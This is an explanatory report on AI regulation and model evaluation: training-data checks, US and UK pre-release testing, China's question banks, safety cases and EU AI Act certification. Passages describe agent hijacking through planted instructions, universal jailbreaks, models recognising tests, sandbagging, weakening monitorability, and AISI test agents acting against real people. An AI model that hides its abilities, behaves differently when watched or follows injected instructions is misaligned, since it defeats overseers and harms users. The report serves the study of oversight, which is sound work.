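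Unlearning is a less expensive remedy, in which the developer adjusts a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. The Chinese standard mentions it as one way to repair a backdoor. But the adjustment often hides knowledge without removing it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) reported that a very small amount of further training on unrelated material restored most of the dangerous abilities that one leading method had suppressed. An authority that accepts unlearning as a remedy therefore has to test whether the suppressed abilities can be restored, as well as checking the repaired model's answers.

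Regulators can also order a company to delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading customers about its use of face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. In Europe, the board of national data protection authorities concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024* that an authority may order the erasure of a model trained on unlawfully processed data, if this is proportionate. Authorities can also temporarily restrict the processing.

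Deletion suits a narrow model trained mostly on unlawfully used data, as Everalbum's was. It is much harder to justify for a general-purpose model when that data is a tiny fraction of the training set and thousands of businesses depend on the product. When Anthropic settled with authors over pirated books in 2025, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the files, but it kept its models. A deletion order also does not remove downloaded copies of an open-weight model, or other models trained on the deleted model's answers.

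### Verifying claims without handing over the data

All these checks assume that the developer has shown the authority the real dataset. A developer could leave out a few embarrassing sources, and a random sample of the rest would look fine. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. Before training, the developer computes a short code, called a hash, from the whole dataset and gives it to the authority. Any later change to the data would produce a different code. If the developer builds the code in layers, the authority can pick 4,000 items at random and confirm that each belongs to the original dataset, without seeing the others.

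This fixes the dataset but doesn't prove that the model was trained on it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check. The developer keeps a record of training, including the order of the data and copies of the model saved along the way. A checker repeats short stretches of the training to see whether they lead from one saved copy to the next. The checker also tests whether each copy predicts the most recent data unusually well, an effect of training that soon fades. Someone still has to see the data, so a developer worried about its secrets would want the check done on its own premises or through an intermediary that both sides trust.

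A zero-knowledge proof would remove even that need. It proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that a given model resulted from training on the dataset behind a given hash. Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). The authority could check the proof in a fraction of a second, but generating it took about 15 minutes per training step for a network of 10 million parameters. Large models have tens of thousands of times as many parameters and train for many thousands of steps, so the method is far from practical for them. It also would not detect tampering. A developer that had unknowingly trained on 250 planted documents could truthfully prove that it had used exactly the dataset it declared.

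## Testing a model before release

Training records show what went into a model but not what it can do, so someone has to test it. CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain do this by agreement with developers. President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. CAISI now appears on its parent institute's website under a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its earlier evaluations carry the old one.

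### One evaluation from start to finish

In 2025 the US CAISI and UK AISI both tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. AISI also tested GPT-5's safeguards. Most public information about this work comes from OpenAI's own account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). However, CAISI (2025) referred readers to that account for the resulting security improvements.

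CAISI's predecessor announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements allow testing before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and experts from other agencies can take part. They aim at "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can still release a model whatever the testers find.

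OpenAI gave AISI far more access than a customer gets, including prototypes of the safeguards, the internal policy on biological misuse, and "helpful-only" versions of the models with some of the guardrails removed. AISI could also read the reasoning of the monitor models that screen for dangerous conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections during the tests, including the system that bans suspicious accounts. This access matters because a product like ChatGPT has several layers of defence, and a tester who sees only a refusal can't tell which layer produced it or whether the others work.

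AISI tested whether someone could get help with biological weapons, and CAISI tested whether an outsider could take over the agent while it was working for a user. CAISI's mandate is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", while AISI also studies subjects such as persuasion. In these projects, neither body tested whether ChatGPT gives biased advice about job applicants, which European law would treat as a serious concern in a hiring tool.

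To measure a model's full ability, which ordinary use may not show, testers use a process called elicitation. They remove refusals where they can, give the model tools and software that lets it work through many steps, and let it use many tokens. Small choices affect the result. When CAISI tested a Chinese model in 2026, the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt format supplied by the developer.

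Evaluators test safeguards by trying to get past them. AISI searched for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the protections for a whole range of harmful requests. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round and AISI attacked them again, with meetings about once a week. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker places instructions in material that the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to.

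AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed its product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its classifiers. Within one business day, it fixed the flaws that CAISI had found. By the end, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Universal attacks were still possible, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account before the attack was ready.

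This testing worked well for finding and repairing faults, but it was much less like an approval. Although CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, it attacked the system after release, and AISI's testing continued through both launches.

### What the published evaluations found

CAISI's most detailed public reports concern Chinese open-weight models, which it can download and test without an agreement. It can do so only after the models are released, when anyone else can download them too.

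In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, from mathematics to hacking. To combine the results, it borrowed a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The resulting scale works like chess ratings:

odds of solving a task = 10^((model's ability − task's difficulty) ÷ 400)

DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task DeepSeek's model solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

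CAISI concluded that the model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results had suggested two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 60%. A developer can choose the benchmarks on which its model does best, and public questions can end up in training data.

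CAISI has an incentive to find American models ahead, since its mandate includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. But it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which rules out the simplest kind of bias, choosing benchmarks after the fact to favor American models. British figures are also broadly consistent with a lag of several months. AISI found that the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

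CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined safeguards as well as ability. The testers ran the model on their own servers and first reproduced some of the developer's published scores to check that they had set it up properly. They then tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches in turning a flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to invited users.

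To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI wrote 30 requests for hacking help that had an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which required the same sort of work without stating a bad purpose, so an attacker who leaves out the motive would face little resistance. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also alter it to stop it refusing, so CAISI's figures measure only how easy it is to misuse the model through prompts.

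UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

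The testers also tried Kimi K3 on a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated network of about 20 machines built for practice attacks. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. They added that the range is easier than most real networks because it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

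Progress on this range has been fast. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's account of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range that no model had solved. Completing the second range is better evidence of improvement than the higher success rate on the first, because with only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes fairly often.

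### China's question banks

Chinese providers test their own models before filing them with the authorities, and the test mostly covers the model's output. The 2024 document that set the sampling rules for training data also calls for three banks of questions, built by the provider, and its 2025 successor kept this method.

| Type of question | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Condition for passing |
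|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risk categories | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

People, keyword filters and classifiers each check a sample of the general answers. The provider should update the banks at least once a month. A chatbot that refused every sensitive question would pass the second bank but fail the third, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender, age and health.

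American officials have been moving towards earlier review too. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, argues that both governments want to review powerful models sooner because enforcement after release may come too late, though China's system is also a tool of political control. The two countries' methods detect different faults. A question bank can show that a chatbot insults an ethnic group, gives unacceptable answers on everyday subjects or refuses harmless questions. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 measured none of these. But a model could pass all three Chinese tests and still be able to break into a company's network, because the tests don't include a network to attack. A refusal also hides what the model knows, so a question bank can't show how dangerous the model would be if someone removed its safeguards.

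The Chinese method is cheap enough to apply to hundreds of services and gives the provider a clear target. Its main weakness is that the provider writes the questions, draws the sample and reports the result. A model that answers 7% of the questions it should refuse has roughly a one in ten chance of passing the refusal test with a sample of 300, so a provider that secretly drew ten samples would probably pass at least once.

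### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, the tester can rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. The model might still answer as many as 1,000 out of 100,000 such requests. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

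The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Rewording 30 requests ten times each produces 300 trials, but they provide closer to 30 trials' worth of information. After 30 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. CAISI's set of malicious hacking requests contains 30. In a paper on this kind of problem, NIST argues that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model to analyse their results.

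Attackers pose a deeper problem because they don't choose requests at random. If one in 10,000 possible attack prompts defeats a model's safeguards, a tester who tries 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding one. An attacker who tries 30,000 has a 95% chance, and can then reuse any successful prompt or post it online. The developer can infer almost nothing about the failure rate after that discovery from the tiny average rate before it.

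Good testers search for the worst case. In its hijacking tests, CAISI selected the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model, then used an automated system to devise new ones. None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It resisted the automated system longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. The useful measure is how much effort an attacker needs, which AISI also reported at the end of its work on ChatGPT. This measure can't guarantee security, because a cleverer attacker may need less effort than the testers did.

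A single success is enough to show that a model can carry out a dangerous task. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is a poor estimate of its reliability because the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker who could make 22 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

### From a score to a decision

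Officials cannot decide whether to allow a release from these scores alone. GPT-5.5 earned almost twice as much credit as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but CAISI tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's outer safeguards switched off. The public gets GPT-5.5 with those safeguards on, while anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its refusals, so the weaker model could easily be more dangerous. Risk also depends on who wants to attack, how well the likely victims defend themselves, what other tools are available and whether defenders get the model first.

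A safety case combines these pieces into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, following the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The operator has to explain why the platform is safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in the explanation. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl, Schuett and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to models that might help with cyberattacks. A developer using the template lists the ways an attack could happen, chooses tasks to stand in for each, and uses the test results to argue that the model lacks the necessary ability.

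A developer that wants to offer a model with Kimi K3's hacking ability through its own website might make the main claim that the release will not noticeably increase successful attacks on small companies. The one success in ten on the range rules out arguing that the model can't complete such an attack, so the developer would have to argue that filters block most attempts, that monitoring identifies people who persist, and that the company can cut off their access in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of attacks on the filters. If the developer published the weights instead, all three claims would fail, even though the model's score would be the same.

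Writing the argument down exposes assumptions that a table of scores does not show. For example, AISI found that attackers would trigger many warnings, but those warnings protect the public only if OpenAI can link them to one person and acts on them. The document can also list the changes, such as a new tool or a larger token budget, that would require retesting.

But a safety case can be persuasive and wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that people who already assumed the Nimrod was safe had treated its safety case as a paperwork exercise. An AI developer with a launch date has at least as strong a reason to believe its own safety case. A safety case also doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable, which is a political decision that Britain has yet to make.

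### Recognised tests and hidden ability

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and had them estimate how likely each was to be a test. In random pairs of one test and one real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then.

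A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, but there is evidence that its beliefs about the test can matter a lot. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* describes an OpenAI experiment in which the stated purpose of a safety test shifted a model's score by 74 points.

Testers have responded by making their scenarios more realistic and by reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Reading the reasoning may be becoming less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported, from tests of unreleased models, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' recognition of tests among the reasons that examining only the final version is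 inadequate. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would gain business from this change, but its argument doesn't depend on that. An evaluator inside the company can compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in the company's daily work.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study from AISI, Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues (2025) had one team train models to hide their abilities and another team try to identify those models. The second team could not do so reliably. Prompts often failed to bring out the hidden skill, but a little further training on a correct example did so consistently. Testers can use this method to reveal hidden abilities if the developer lets them train the model, which is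 much more intrusive than sending it questions. However, the same training sometimes improved honest models, so an improvement does not prove deception.

More often, tests miss some of a model's ability for mundane reasons. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one common programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and token budgets. On AISI's cyber range, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. A criminal might well pay for more, since 100 million tokens would cost about $350 at DeepSeek's listed output price in April 2026. CAISI guards against some of these errors by reproducing developers' scores and using the settings they recommend, but a test still shows only the minimum a model can do.

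### Time, access and staff

Testers often have little time. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days, compared with months for an earlier model. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Automation helps with fixed benchmarks, but CAISI's experts needed further analysis to see that two apparently harmless flaws in ChatGPT Agent were dangerous together.

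In a week of testing Kimi K3, a team ran a selection of cyber evaluations. They based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark, so the margin of error was wider than for other models, and they rightly called the assessment preliminary. The 30-day review window in the American framework would allow more time, but still far less than the roughly three months that AISI and OpenAI spent on repeated rounds of attack and repair. Industry will resist a much longer window. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks", according to Carvao. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaboration yields more than a single evaluation before launch, which suggests that testers need early access more than a long delay before release.

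Some developers of open-weight models have started to leave time for testing before release. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 and gave access to selected partners first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the journalists Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay.

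AISI's access to models depends on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn that its way of working, which relies on seeing models before release, has come under threat. The case for the voluntary approach is that developers share more when they cooperate than they would under compulsion. The OpenAI case partly supports this, since the company built special configurations for AISI that ordinary inspection powers would not have produced. But a developer can withdraw that help at any time, and it has most reason to do so when it expects a bad result.

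Both bodies also have to compete for staff. AISI pays less than private companies, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing leading technical experts into government and finding dozens of vulnerabilities. CAISI has had more trouble with its place in government. In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The move might get test results to decision-makers faster, but it would also put the people who test models directly under people with a political interest in the results.

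Even a well-staffed tester needs a secure environment for its tests. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one test acted against real people, and resumed most of its testing only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI now restricts internet access more tightly and monitors evaluations as they run. The restrictions make the tests less realistic, because AISI had allowed internet access to give its agents the tools that a real attacker would have.

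## Certification against set requirements in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a legal standard for judging the test results of high-risk systems. British and American testers have no such standard. A company cannot sell a high-risk system in the EU until it has been checked against the Act's requirements, though for most high-risk systems the company does the check itself. The law already sets out the procedure, but companies do not have to follow it until December 2027 at the earliest.

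### One product from design to market

Take a company in Rotterdam that wants to sell software for ranking job applicants, which the Act classes as high-risk.

The company starts with risk management, which Article 9 requires throughout the product's life. It must identify and reduce the harms its software could foreseeably cause, including through misuse. It might find that the software marks down people with career gaps, which would hurt mothers returning to work. It could then remove employment dates from the software's input and test whether that fixes the problem. The company must choose its metrics and thresholds before testing, but the Act does not specify them. One company might allow women's chance of reaching the shortlist to be two percentage points lower than men's, while a competitor might allow a gap of ten.

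The software must also keep logs, come with instructions for employers, let a person oversee and overrule it, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security. In its technical documentation, the company explains how it has met all these requirements, describes the software's design and the origin of the training data, and includes signed test reports. If the software runs on another company's language model, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the Rotterdam company to agree in writing with the supplier on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine.

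The Act also requires a quality management system, which concerns the company more than the product. It sets out who approves design changes, how staff test the software, how the company reports serious incidents and who is responsible for each task. This helps an inspector tell whether a good test result came from an established procedure or from one engineer's care.

The company must then complete a conformity assessment. For hiring software, it does this itself through "internal control", and no outsider has to read the documentation. The company checks that its quality system follows the Act, that the documentation shows the software meets the requirements, and that the way it built the software and plans to monitor it matches the documentation.

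The guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* describes three steps that remain before the company can sell the software. First, the company signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the product and which it must keep for ten years. It then adds the CE mark, in digital form if it supplies the software digitally. Finally, it registers the software in an EU database. The public entry for a hiring tool includes its purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, and a copy of the declaration, but not the technical documentation, which stays with the company.

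### When an outside body has to check

Article 43 sets out two routes, internal control and assessment by a notified body. All the listed uses except biometrics go through internal control. Legislators chose this partly because certifiers had little experience with AI outside regulated products. The Commission can move listed uses to assessment by a notified body without a new law, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

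According to Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), providers of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or infer emotions from them, may choose either route if they have applied harmonised standards (official technical standards that spell out the Act's requirements). If the standards do not exist, or the provider has followed only some of them, it must use a notified body unless it has applied substitute specifications issued by the Commission. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale, takes the notified body's place, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*.

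Products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own product law. If medical device law requires a notified body to assess software that reads scans for tumours, that body checks the AI requirements during the same assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own goods if it follows harmonised standards. The 2026 amendments keep this option, but only for manufacturers that also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The amendments also move machinery out of this scheme, and the Commission will write AI requirements into the machinery rules instead.

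| System | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring and credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | Normally a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law specifies, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

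A notified body examines the provider's quality system and technical documentation, and it has access to the training and test data. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. If a system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again.

The amendments also gave the Commission a role in the procedure. Its AI Office now supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it, but the Commission must delegate the work to a notified body at the provider's expense. This is the closest the EU comes to certifying AI systems itself, but it will affect few products, mostly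 biometric ones.

### What a certificate covers

Only the notified body route produces a certificate. The certificate covers a particular system for a stated purpose, so a certificate for software that detects drowsy drivers would not let the provider sell the same software for judging shoppers' moods. The notified body must approve any changes that could affect compliance.

Certificates for AI in regulated products last up to five years, and those for listed uses up to four, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44*. The notified body can renew them after a fresh assessment. If it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal.

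The Rotterdam company has no certificate that could expire or that a certifier could withdraw. Its declaration remains valid until the company changes the product or an authority finds a fault.

### The missing standards

The Act's requirements are too general to work as a checklist. For example, it requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without specifying how to measure it. European product law leaves such details to standards bodies, in this case a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC whose members include many industry experts. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies may use other methods, but then they have to prove compliance themselves.

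*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports that work on the standards overran its 2025 target. This is partly because fairness is harder to standardise than the strength of a bolt. The acceptable gap between men and women in a hiring tool's results is a political question as much as a technical one, and a standard that gave a figure would in practice settle it for the whole of Europe. Companies can already obtain certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI and, as Autischer and colleagues point out, does not establish that any particular system complies.

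By July 2026 the delay had stalled the whole scheme. According to the amending regulation, compliance cost more than expected because standards were late and national authorities were set up late. The regulation postponed the rules for listed uses by 16 months from 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year. The Commission had proposed letting the rules start earlier if it found that standards and guidance were ready. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which give companies certainty but apply even if the standards are not ready.

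The postponement covers the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers, but not the articles on assessment procedures and certificates, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The EU therefore has a certification procedure in force but no binding requirements to certify systems against.

Older systems get a further concession. If the Rotterdam company sells its first copy on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling that version without any assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. The concession spares companies from reassessing products that customers already use, but it gives them a reason to launch just before the deadline.

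If the standards are still unfinished in December 2027, hiring software can still go on the market, because its maker can assess it directly against the Act's general wording. The delay would be more harmful for biometric systems, because without standards or substitute specifications every provider would need a notified body, and the notified bodies would have no agreed criteria to apply.

There may be few notified bodies for the AI Act. The Commission lists notified bodies in a public database called NANDO, but it appears to have published no total for the Act, and compliance vendors quote totals without giving a source. Indirect evidence suggests a shortage. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national authorities, found that a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming these authorities, most member states were behind schedule. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles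 In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries were late in appointing the authorities that approve assessors of AI medical devices.

The amendments are meant to increase the supply of bodies that can assess AI. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may assess the AI in those products before receiving a separate AI designation, if an authority has already verified their independence and competence. They must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028. According to the regulation's introductory text, this power lasts 18 months, so it would expire six months before the product rules take effect. The article itself sets only the deadline for applying, so it may let these bodies continue while they wait for a decision, but the wording is unclear.

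### A trial of self-certification

Autischer and colleagues put a facial emotion recognition system through a complete cycle of self-certification. The system came from RIOT, an art installation whose film changes according to the emotions that software infers from the viewer's face. The original software was no longer in development, so the team rebuilt it and assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They then corrected the faults and assessed it again. They had time to cover only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness.

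The rebuilt model chose between anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right about 54% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 25%. This looked tolerable on paper, but testing showed that the model gave its chosen answer a probability of only about 27%. The team also measured its entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each answer. With four answers, the highest possible value is ln(4) ≈ 1.386, reached when the model considers all of them equally likely. The rebuilt model scored 1.38. The original documentation had reported only accuracy, so an assessor reading it would not have learned how uncertain the model was. An assessor also could not have judged fairness, because the training images carried no information about race, age or sex.

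The team added images, used software to estimate each person's demographic group, and trained a larger model. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the team's 60% minimum, though this figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one because the mix of images had changed. Accuracy ranged from about 62% for African-American faces to nearly 70% for white ones. The team called this gap acceptable but gave no numerical limit. Accuracy was only 46% for people over 70, but the team could not find more images of them and reasoned that they were not the installation's main audience. The system passed on both dimensions.

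The catalogue helped the developers find faults they would otherwise have missed and build a better model. The trial is less encouraging as evidence that a company can judge its own product. The team decided which gaps mattered and which dimensions to leave out. It also counted a rise in the model's confidence to 79% as an improvement in reliability. An independent examiner might well have objected, because a reliable model should be about as confident as it is accurate. If 79% is an average over all the test images, the old model was underconfident and the new one is overconfident, by about ten percentage points.

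Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that passing does not establish legal compliance, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and the Act requires its own procedure. Emotion recognition belongs to the biometric group, so under Article 43 the provider could not lawfully certify the art installation without outside assessment unless harmonised standards or substitute specifications existed. The Act does not require outside assessment of software that decides who gets a job interview.

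### Whether self-assessment is only paperwork

Critics of internal control say that a company can satisfy it with a well-written file. The emotion recognition trial partly supports them, since testing exposed a serious weakness that was not apparent from the documents. But the developers ran those tests, and the Act requires tests too. It is more worrying that a company sets its own thresholds and faces no immediate challenge if they are lenient.

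Defenders reply that authorities and courts can later hold the company to what it wrote in the file. If the company set a threshold there and then ignored it, the file is evidence against it. National authorities can demand the documentation and datasets, and in some cases the source code. A company that breaks the requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

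This works only if companies expect to be inspected. For small companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures, so if the Rotterdam company has a turnover of €20 million, it risks at most €600,000. If it has a 1% chance each year of an inspection that leads to the full fine, the expected fine is €6,000 a year, probably much less than a thorough study of bias would cost. An order to withdraw the product would hurt the company more, but that also depends on an inspection. Many member states were slow even to name their authorities, so the chance may be below 1% in the early years.

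Liability law puts more pressure on the makers of some products than others. The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a patient shows that a diagnostic tool did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the injury they suffered, a court must presume that the tool was defective. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the loss of a job opportunity. An applicant rejected by hiring software would have to rely on discrimination law, usually against the employer, and would first have to suspect that the software was unfair. A proposed directive on AI liability would have made it easier to obtain evidence in such cases, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

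The criticism is therefore weakest for medical devices, which often need an outside assessment anyway, and strongest for hiring, credit and education, where the company assesses itself and the people harmed may never find out. Sending all these systems to notified bodies would overwhelm the few that exist. Authorities could do more at lower cost by picking products at random from the EU database and repeating the companies' tests. The Act already gives them most of the powers they need, but it does not provide the staff.

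### Why general-purpose models get no certificate

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, does not go through this procedure. The consolidated text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines both conformity assessment and the CE mark by reference to the requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements depend on what a system is for, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Legislators also had no agreed test of dangerous capabilities that they could have written into a standard.

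The Act instead gives the developers of these models continuing duties. Developers of models in the systemic-risk class must evaluate their models and keep them secure, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The evaluations must include attacks on the models' safeguards. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

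Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework stating in advance how much risk it will accept. It then assesses each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. If the risk exceeds what the framework allows, the developer must not release the model. It also sends the AI Office a report on its assessment. The developer sets its own limits, as it does under internal control, but here a regulator receives its reasoning without having to request it.

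Following the code gives a developer less protection than following a harmonised standard. The amending regulation says that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A developer that has signed the code can cite it as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office can still conclude that the developer broke the law. A developer that has not signed must show by other means that it complies.

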